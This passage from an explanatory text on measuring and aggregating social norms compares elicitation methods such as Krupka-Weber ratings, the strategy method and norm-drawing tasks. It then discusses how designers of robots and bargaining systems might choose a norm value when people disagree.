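| Guessing the judges' ratings, unpaid | −0.41 | −0.68 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Matching game, paid | −0.42 | −0.64 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Matching game, unpaid | −0.40 | −0.57 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

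Every group rated taking as less appropriate than giving, even when the final amounts were the same, so Krupka and Weber's main finding also held outside a student sample. Payment made no significant difference, but the gap between the two ratings was almost twice as large for plain judgements as for the paid matching game. Most of that difference came from the giving version, where people making plain judgements were more lenient towards small gifts. The two groups condemned taking about equally.

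Huffman and colleagues suggest that the matching game blurs the distinction between giving and taking. A player who has to guess what others will guess may base the guess on the amounts of money, which are the same in both versions. Confusion about the task could have a similar effect, and almost half the players in the matching games got the comprehension question wrong at first.

The figures for confusion are hard to compare across groups, though, because the plain judges chose between the right answer and an obviously wrong one, while the other groups also saw a tempting third option, reporting their own beliefs. The contradiction in Krupka and Weber's original wording can't fully explain the confusion either. The unpaid matching group made more mistakes than the paid group, even though its instructions plainly asked for a guess and the paid group's instructions kept the contradiction.

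Nobody knows how much worse people really consider taking to be, so a bigger gap is not necessarily more accurate. Huffman and colleagues therefore checked which ratings best predicted behaviour.

### How much the predictions differed

The behaviour came from 106 students in Krupka and Weber's original study, 52 of whom had played the standard game and 54 the bully game. The prediction assumes that each action has an appeal:

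appeal = β × money kept + γ × average rating

The higher an action's appeal, the more likely people are to choose it, much as in the Bradley-Terry model. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) explain in *Experimental methods* that the ratio of γ to β measures how much money people will give up for a more appropriate action.

Suppose the price is $3 per rating point, a number chosen only for illustration. With Krupka and Weber's own ratings, the appeal of each action in dollars is:

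| | Keep all $10 | Split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 10 − 3 × 0.80 = 7.60 | 5 + 3 × 0.87 = 7.61 |
| Bully game | 10 − 3 × 0.90 = 7.30 | 5 + 3 × 0.93 = 7.79 |

The two actions are almost equally attractive in the standard game, but the equal split is more attractive in the bully game. The model therefore predicts more equal splits in the bully game, and the students did choose the equal split more often there. The ratings from all five tasks led to this prediction.

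Huffman and colleagues compared the five using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower when a model fits better. Plain judgements scored 417.8 and the paid matching game 419.6. The two groups that guessed the judges' ratings scored 421.3 without payment and 421.5 with it, and the unpaid matching game came last at 422.5.

The lead of plain judgements is very small. Each model has two parameters, so the scores convert into the typical probability that a model gave to the action a student chose. That probability was 14.2% with plain judgements, 14.1% with the paid matching game and 13.9% with the unpaid one, compared with 9.1% for picking among the eleven actions at random. Krupka and Weber's original ratings scored 420.9, 1.3 worse than the new ratings from the same paid task. The gap of 1.9 between the two best methods is not much larger than the gap between these two sets of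 ratings, so another sample could easily reverse their order.

The model also used one group's ratings to predict a different group's choices. The test therefore shows that average ratings help predict how a group behaves, but not that someone who calls it very inappropriate to keep all $10 would share the money herself.

Huffman and colleagues asked their judges what is "socially" appropriate, which the instructions defined as what most people agree is correct or ethical. They also advise caution because, where a norm is contested, respondents might instead report their own view or whichever view makes them look good.

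Aycinena and colleagues ranked the methods differently after testing them on three versions of the dictator game, which varied who held the money at the start. They compared Krupka and Weber's matching game with the two-stage method and a new method, in which people divide 100 tokens among the actions according to moral worth and then predict how others divided theirs. Ratings from the matching game predicted choices best. When tested on short stories about everyday situations, all three methods identified existing norms, but the matching game was less likely than the others to indicate a norm where none existed.

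The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The two-stage method measures the norm by the second-stage guesses, and in Huffman and colleagues' data, too, the paid matching game fitted slightly better than those guesses. Plain judgements came out ahead only because Huffman and colleagues treated the first stage as a separate measure. The answer format may also matter. The two-stage method often asks only for the most appropriate action, but modelling people's choices also requires knowing how bad the other actions are. Huffman and colleagues had every group rate every action, which removed this disadvantage.

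For an engineer who needs a norm value, the choice of method hardly mattered in this game. In the standard game, the smallest approved gift was $3.49 for the pooled paid groups in Huffman and colleagues' study, $3.51 for the unpaid groups, and $3.53 in Krupka and Weber's original ratings. In the bully game, the corresponding figures were $4.22, $4.26 and $4.09.

### Saying in advance what one would do

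Counterfactual probing assumes that people can say what they would do in a situation they aren't in. Direct setting would assume this too if a researcher described several norms and asked people for a claim under each.

Economists have been testing a related assumption for decades, because many of their experiments use the strategy method. A player states in advance what she will do in every case that might arise, and her answer for the case that does arise counts as her decision. In the alternative, called direct response, she decides after seeing what happens.

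The strategy method yields much more data than direct response. In one experiment by Charness and Rabin, 66 first players could end the game or pass the decision to a partner, and only five passed it. The strategy method produced 66 decisions by partners, where direct response would have produced five.

Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, collected 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine had mixed results. García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2020), in *Hot versus cold behavior in centipede games*, still called the debate unresolved.

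The clearest pattern in the survey is that people punish more when they face an actual offence than when they say in advance what they would do.

| Situation | Punished or rejected, live | Punished or rejected, stated in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A player sends a deceptive message, then makes a harmful choice | 56% | 28% |
| A player sends an honest message, then makes the same choice | 27% | 12% |
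| A player makes a selfish move that is cheap to punish | 42% | 0% |
| A proposer offers an unequal split in a simplified ultimatum game | 44% | 30% |
| A proposer offers 3 out of 10 in an ultimatum game | almost 90% | about 50% |

The first two rows come from the same experiment. In a fifth experiment, by Falk and colleagues, cooperative players imposed penalties on uncooperative ones that were nearly twice as high when they decided live. Brandts and Charness calculate that if the method made no difference, all five experiments would differ in this direction only once in 32 times. That is suggestive, but five experiments are few. In a sixth game, where punishment was expensive, hardly anyone punished under either method.

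The last row matters most for the ultimatum game, because an offer of 3 out of 10 is equivalent to a claim of 700 out of 1000. The experiment, by Oxoby and McLeish, found similar overall acceptance rates with both methods (77% live and 82% in advance) because most offers were more generous than 3 out of 10, so these averages don't show the difference at 700. A researcher who estimated the norm from responders' advance answers would conclude that half of them tolerate a claim that almost all of them reject in practice. Similarly, a survey that asked shoppers whether they would complain about a robot 50 cm behind them might well undercount the complaints.

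Not every ultimatum experiment has found this. In one by Armentier, responders named the smallest offer they would accept, then saw the real offer and could try to change their decision. They did so only 6% of the time, mostly when the offer was just below their minimum. But people may be reluctant to abandon a minimum they have just committed to, so this is a weaker test than comparing separate groups.

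The wording of the question can matter even more than its timing. Blount and Bazerman asked some responders in a $10 ultimatum game for the smallest amount they would accept, and asked others whether they would accept each of a series of hypothetical offers. The median minimum was $5 in the first group and $2.50 in the second. In terms of claims, these minimums correspond to limits of 500 and 750.

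All of these people were responding to an offer, whereas counterfactual probing and direct setting are ways of questioning the proposer. Two other experiments in the survey come closer to the proposer's situation. Fischbacher and Gächter asked people how much they would pay into a common fund for each of 21 possible average contributions by the rest of their group, and also had them make real contributions. The first task resembles direct setting, with the others' average contribution in place of the norm value. The two methods gave almost identical mean contributions. In Cason and Mui's experiment, people either divided $40 after learning how someone else had divided it, or said in advance how they would respond to each of 21 possible divisions. The results of the two methods did not differ significantly.

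These findings are encouraging for averages, but a profiling agent estimates the weights of individuals. Fischbacher and Gächter counted a person as consistent if her real contribution was within two tokens of her stated one, and most people met that standard in at least seven rounds out of ten. Two tokens are a tenth of the range, or 100 on a scale of 1000. If a proposer's stated claims are off by 100 at one of two norm values 500 apart, the estimate of her weight is off by 100/500 = 0.2.

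Brandts and Charness found no case in which an experimental change affected advance answers but not live decisions. For norms, this suggests that people who say they would claim more where the norm value is higher probably would, although the exact size of the increase is less certain. However, some effects can appear only in live decisions. In a set of simplified ultimatum games, responders' live decisions depended somewhat on which other offers the proposer could have made, but their advance answers did not.

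All four clear differences came from experiments in which people answered for at most two cases. This is surprising, because a long list of cases seems harder to imagine. Three of the four came from games that people played only once, so experience may help people give answers that match what they do. Reinhard Selten, who introduced the method in 1967, had his participants play live before they stated their strategies. Researchers could similarly let proposers play several ordinary rounds before asking them about other norms.

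Counterfactual probing still goes beyond what these experiments tested. In the strategy method, the described case may actually occur, and the player's answer then affects her earnings. In counterfactual probing, a proposer might imagine that a past rejection was an acceptance, but she knows it wasn't, and her answer doesn't affect her earnings.

### When choices and reasons disagree

People can also contradict themselves within a single survey. Someone might support a subsidy for solar panels that most of its backers favour for the sake of the environment, but write only about saving money. Liscio and colleagues studied such conflicts in the Dutch energy consultation. They compared five ways of using a person's points and written reasons to rank her moral values, such as cost-effectiveness, protecting the landscape and self-determination:

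1. Count how often the person's reasons mention each value.
2. Ignore the reasons, and give each value the points that the person gave to the policies it is relevant to.
3. Start from the points, and use the reasons only to break ties.
4. Start from the points, but correct them when a reason mentions a lower-ranked value and not a higher-ranked one. The higher-ranked value then no longer counts for that policy.
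5. Make similar corrections when the reasons for two policies conflict with each other.

The last four methods require specifying which values are relevant to which policies. Liscio and colleagues counted a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 reasons across all participants linked the two.

Suppose a resident gives 60 points to generating energy at a few large sites and 40 to leaving matters to the market. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to both policies, so it gets 100 points. The landscape is relevant only to the first, so it gets 60. But her reason for choosing the large sites mentions only the landscape, so the fourth method stops counting cost-effectiveness for that policy. Cost-effectiveness drops to 40 points, and the landscape ranks first.

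Two evaluators who knew the consultation read people's choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Applying the fifth, fourth and third methods in that order produced estimates that matched the evaluators' judgments best, and much better than using the points alone. Counting only the reasons did nearly as well. The fifth method on its own did slightly worse than the points.

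This is weaker support for trusting reasons than it seems. The points were a poor baseline because cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so it came first or tied for first for every participant, however they divided their points. The evaluators often disagreed with each other. They had also read the same reasons as the program, so a match shows that the program interpreted a person as another reader would. Nobody asked the participants, the only people who could have said whether the interpretation was right.

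Starting with the people whose choices and reasons conflicted most worked no better than picking people at random. It was also not clearly better than picking the reasons that the program was least sure how to label. Conflicts may have been too common to be informative. On average, the ranking from a person's points and the ranking from their reasons were 8 apart, on a measure where a complete reversal counts as 20.

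When choices and reasons conflict, the fourth method gives priority to the reasons. Liscio and colleagues base this on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that to value something is partly to treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. The rule works well for a resident whose points only crudely express what she thinks, but badly for someone whose stated reasons are more respectable than her real ones. If a proposer claimed 800 and wrote that fairness matters most to her, a program with this rule would record fairness as her top value.

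### Bad measurement or broken norm

Suppose another proposer says that 500 is the normal claim, and then claims 700. She may accept the norm and follow it only halfway, for example because she would like 900 and has a value weight of 0.5:

0.5 × 900 + 0.5 × 500 = 700

Or she may really think that 700 is normal and have said 500 because it sounded better, in which case the measurement is wrong. She may also be unsure what the norm is. Charness and colleagues describe an experiment by Schmidt in which people complied less when they were uncertain about the norm. They also describe one by Carpenter and Robbett in which some people cared more about the outcome and others more about following the norm.

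The mismatch alone can't show which explanation is right. What people do will differ from even a perfectly measured norm if they also want money, which is why Huffman and colleagues' model has separate terms for the norm and for money. An engineer who changed the norm value to 700 because people claim 700 would be assuming that nobody breaks a norm they accept.

How the proposer treats other people is better evidence of what she considers normal. If she rejects a claim of 700 when she plays the responder, she probably doesn't think claiming that much is normal. The decision has to be live, because people tolerate less than they say in advance they would. Even then, she might reject 700 out of envy. Concealment can also show that people know about a norm. The Ik who hunted alone to avoid sharing evidently knew that others expected them to share.

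People can also accept a strict rule and then fail to apply it. In an experiment by Offerman and colleagues, players wrote down a strategy for a game of cooperation and also made a live choice. Without advice, 3 of 31 choices departed from the player's own strategy. When the experimenters recommended refusing to cooperate after someone else had failed to, 8 of 30 did. These players had typically adopted the recommended strategy but kept cooperating when it required them to stop. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a person's answer can accurately report their rule and still poorly predict what they will do.

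A measurement of a norm is more suspect when the answer changes with the question, or when the measured norm changes and behaviour doesn't. The minimum offer was $5 or $2.50 depending on the question, so neither is a safe value for the norm. Ratings of the dictator game do better on both counts. The smallest approved gift hardly changed between studies, and students split the money equally more often in the version where people more strongly condemn keeping it all.

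How much a mismatch matters depends on what the machine has to do. A program that bargains with people has to predict their claims, so it needs data on both the norm and how far people depart from it. A robot in a queue needs the distance that people find acceptable. If its designers copied the distances that hurried shoppers keep, it would stand too close even when it had no need to hurry.

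## Finding one norm when people disagree

Even if every person's answer is clear and matches what she does, the group may have no single norm value. Suppose ten people state the highest claim that a proposer may make in the ultimatum game:

500, 500, 500, 520, 540, 550, 750, 780, 800, 800

Six of them think a proposer should take little more than half, and four would let her take three quarters or more. The most common answer is 500, the median is 545 and the mean is 624. The mean falls between the two groups, so six people would find it too generous to the proposer and four would find it too strict.

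The four tolerant people would at least put up with a claim of 624, but if a norm sets a target instead of an upper limit, the mean can be wrong for everyone. Suppose half the staff of an office expect a delivery robot to keep 50 cm from the left wall of a two-metre corridor, and the other half expect 50 cm from the right wall. The mean position is the middle of the corridor, where the robot gets in everybody's way.

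### Measuring the disagreement

The standard deviation of the ten limits is about 131. A group whose limits were spread evenly from 400 to 850 would have almost the same mean and standard deviation, but no camps. Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) argue that measures of polarisation usually neglect groups of similar people, although the idea of polarisation depends on them. Their own measure is based on splitting people into two groups of equal size.

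Researchers call a norm tight when people's behaviour or opinions cluster together, loose when they are spread out, and polarised when they gather at opposite ends. All three kinds of norm can have the same average. Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues point out that much social science nevertheless describes other people's behaviour by its average or most common value.

"Tight" and "loose" also describe whole cultures. In a survey of 33 nations, a tight culture was one with many strong norms and little tolerance of deviance. Discover's *Loose vs. tight societies* lists Singapore, Japan and Pakistan among the tight cultures, and New Zealand, the Netherlands and the United States among the loose ones. This usage is closer to latitude. A country might seem loose because everyone tolerates a lot, or because people are strict about different things.

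To measure how opinion is spread, a researcher can ask people to predict the whole range of answers instead of the most common one. Charness and colleagues describe a method of this kind that Dimant published in 2023. In the example they show, players can pay 0 to 4 tokens into a common fund. One group plays the game and says what a player should do. A second group divides 10 points among the five amounts, giving more points to the amounts that they think a member of the first group was more likely to name. Each prediction earns, in dollars,

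0.5 + (share of points on the true answer) − 0.5 × (sum of the squared shares)

Suppose a participant thinks that half the first group said 0 tokens and half said 4. If she puts all her points on 4, she earns $1 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 50 cents on average. If she puts five points on each, she earns 75 cents either way. If she puts all her points on the average, 2, she earns nothing. She therefore earns more on average by reporting the split. Dimant found a strong relationship between these predictions and how people behaved.

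The payment rule encourages honest answers only from people who don't mind risk. The points also don't show which amounts people disapprove of, because an amount with no points might be forbidden or merely unpopular.

The spread of opinion about each action also doesn't show which opinions are held by the same person. Suppose half the office staff approve of a robot passing on the left, and half approve of it passing on the right. There may be two camps that each accept only one side. Or half the staff may accept either side, while the other half don't want robots in the corridor at all. Choosing a side would please half the staff in both cases, but banning the robot would please the other half only in the second case.

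*Measuring Norm Pluralism and Tolerance* (Panizza, Dimant and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with the Norm-Drawing Task. A participant draws a view by rating every available action, then draws as many other views as she thinks people hold. She then estimates how many people in 100 hold each view. Her percentage chance of a bonus is the overlap between her estimates and the average of everyone else's. If she gives 60 to "left only" and 40 to "right only", and the others' estimates average 50 and 30 for these views and 20 for "either side", the overlap is 50 + 30 = 80, so she has an 80% chance of the bonus.

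Participants drew four to five views on average, even for the dictator game, where average ratings clearly favor an equal split. People therefore seem to disagree in ways the average doesn't show, or at least they believe they do.

Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring norm pluralism and perceived polarization in US politics*, used the same task on topics where they already knew groups disagreed. They asked 996 Americans about issues such as immigration, guns and abortion. Some participants guessed the most common rating of each policy among Americans, as in Krupka and Weber's matching game. Their average answers revealed little on polarised issues. Other participants drew the different views that Americans might hold. For immigration, the two views they thought most common resembled the norms that Republicans and Democrats had separately reported for their own parties. But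 participants expected only 35% of Americans to hold either view, so describing two opposing camps would also leave out most people.

### Combining the answers with a formula

Once a researcher knows how people disagree, she may still need one answer. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, use a formula that includes several ways of combining answers as special cases. It looks for the shared answer that makes the total disagreement as small as possible:

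total disagreement = (sum over all people of w × |person's answer − shared answer|^p)^(1/p)

Here w is how much a person's answer counts (not the value weight from the ultimatum game), and p determines how much large gaps matter. With p = 1, one gap of 200 counts as much as two gaps of 100. With p = 2, it counts as much as four gaps of 100. As p approaches infinity, only the largest gap counts. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it favours the majority, and p = ∞ egalitarian, because it protects the person who disagrees most.

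The formula gives these results for the ten limits, if everyone counts equally. The most common answer is included for comparison.

| Rule | Shared limit | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 500 | 124 | 300 |
| p = 1 (median) | 545 | 112 | 255 |
| p = 2 (mean) | 624 | 127 | 176 |
| p = ∞ (midpoint of the extremes) | 650 | 132 | 150 |

With p = 1, any value from 540 to 550 does equally well, and the table shows the middle one.

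The midpoint keeps the largest distance from anyone's answer as small as possible, but it depends only on the lowest and highest answers. If one of the people who said 800 had said 1000, the midpoint would have risen to 750, so anyone who wants a higher limit has a reason to exaggerate. The median would have stayed at 545. But the median can jump when the camps are nearly equal in size. If the people who said 540 and 550 had both said 750, the median would have been 750.

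Lera-Leri and colleagues used the formula to combine moral values, not norm values. Some of their data came from a public consultation on energy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Residents divided points among six options that policymakers and a panel of 45 citizens had drawn up. The two options with the highest averages were almost opposites. Letting the municipality take the lead averaged 29 points, and letting residents do it themselves averaged 22. The averages don't show whether the same people supported both.

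The researchers estimated how each of 795 residents ranked five moral values and combined the rankings. In the table, 1 is the highest rank and 5 is the lowest.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

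Going from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduced the largest gap between a resident's ranking and the shared one from three positions to two, and raised the average gap by no more than 8%. But the p = ∞ ranking puts all five values in third place, so it gives the municipality no guidance. If one resident ranks a value first and another ranks it last, p = ∞ puts it in the middle, regardless of how the other 793 residents rank it.

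Siding with the majority, by setting p = 1, can be just as unhelpful. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined residents' views about which values were relevant to which options. The most common link, made by 45% of residents, was between leadership and the option in which the municipality takes the lead. With p = 1, any link made by fewer than half the residents becomes zero, so the combined answer was that no value was relevant to any option.

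The choice of p can reverse a decision. In survey data from 34 European countries, weighted by population, the combined preference for religiosity over permissiveness was 0.44 with p = 1, 0.50 (just under half) with p = 2, 0.52 with p = 3 and 0.58 with p = ∞. Religiosity wins above one half, so the decision changes between p = 2 and p = 3. With p = ∞, the result is halfway between the highest and lowest national values, Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22, so a country's population no longer matters.

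Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how the result changes with p before choosing a value for it. That makes the consequences clear, but it also lets them pick the p that gives the answer they wanted. It would be safer to agree on p before anyone sees the data.

### One number for everyone

Designers of a normative system could use such a formula to adopt one number. The best argument for this is predictability. A rule that robots keep left would suit only half the office at first, but everyone would soon know where to walk.

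The main drawback of settling on one norm is that the system either takes one camp's side or follows a compromise that few people want. An experiment on cooperation suggests that people may not move towards a compromise by themselves. Dimant and his co-authors varied the spread and shape of the behaviour that participants faced. When that behaviour was polarised, most participants chose an extreme action, although an intermediate one would have been less risky. The experiment was about what other people do, so its result may not apply to what they approve of.

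A single number could also make enforcement harsher than people want. In the 2023 experiment by Panizza and colleagues, participants could punish others for breaking norms, and those who had drawn only one norm punished more often and more severely than those who had drawn several. The researchers didn't control how many norms each person believed in, so a strict temperament might explain both the belief in a single norm and the harsher punishment. But if seeing several norms does make people more lenient, a machine that fines every claim above 545 would be less lenient than many people are.

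### A number for each group

Designers could instead keep several norm values, much as researchers learned three sets of weights for groups of Swiss travellers. In the example, setting limits of 525 for the first camp and 775 for the second would give everyone a limit within 25 of their own answer, whereas the best single limit leaves someone 150 away.

Using different settings for different groups works well when the groups rarely meet. The John Templeton Foundation's *We're Getting More Tolerant* reports that the survey of 90 societies found cultures still differ in how tight their norms are, so a robot maker has some reason to vary settings by country.

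The main drawback of separate limits is that the system has to decide who belongs to which group, and what to do when members of different groups deal with each other. If a proposer from the tolerant group claims 750 and a responder from the strict group refuses, both have followed their own group's norm, so the limits don't settle the dispute.

Familiar groups can also be a poor guide to what their members think. Panizza and colleagues asked people in each political party to draw the views within it and estimate how common each was. Democrats estimated that 76% of their party considered it appropriate for same-sex couples both to date and to marry. Republicans saw much less agreement in their own party on guns. The view they drew most often, that all the proposed policies against gun violence were appropriate, had an average estimate of only 13%, and the opposite view, that none were, had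 14%. These are members' guesses rather than counts of opinion, but a system that assigned norms by party would probably do fairly well on same-sex relationships and badly on gun policy.

### Asking or deferring where people disagree

A third policy is to treat the range where people disagree as uncertain. All ten people accept a claim of 500 or less, and none accepts a claim above 800. The system could apply the norm automatically to claims outside this range and, for claims within it, ask the people involved or defer to a human. The best argument for this policy is that the system doesn't have to take sides in a dispute that more data can't settle. The person it asks can also mention facts that a survey left out, such as that the proposer did most of the work.

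One extreme answer could widen the zone, so the designers might ignore any view that fewer than three people share. In this example, doing so only narrows the zone to between 500 and 780.

The main drawback is that the system would interrupt often, because people often behave in ways that others disagree about. If first-round claims followed a normal curve with the average and spread that Cooper and Dutcher found in human games, about 64% would fall between 500 and 780. A system that stopped to ask about two claims in three would be hard to use. Asking also takes time, which a robot doesn't have when someone is walking towards it in a corridor. It needs a default for such cases, so its designers still have to choose a number.

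They could revise that number as people respond to it. Ajmeri and colleagues propose that a system should treat repeated objections to a norm as a sign that it may need changing, while a single violation may be noise. They also want to measure the mismatch between norms and moral values in a way that accounts for minorities as well as the majority. This is a research agenda without results so far, and it doesn't specify how many objections should be enough to reconsider a norm. In the example, a default of 545 would draw objections from the four tolerant people, and raising it to 750 would draw objections from the other six.
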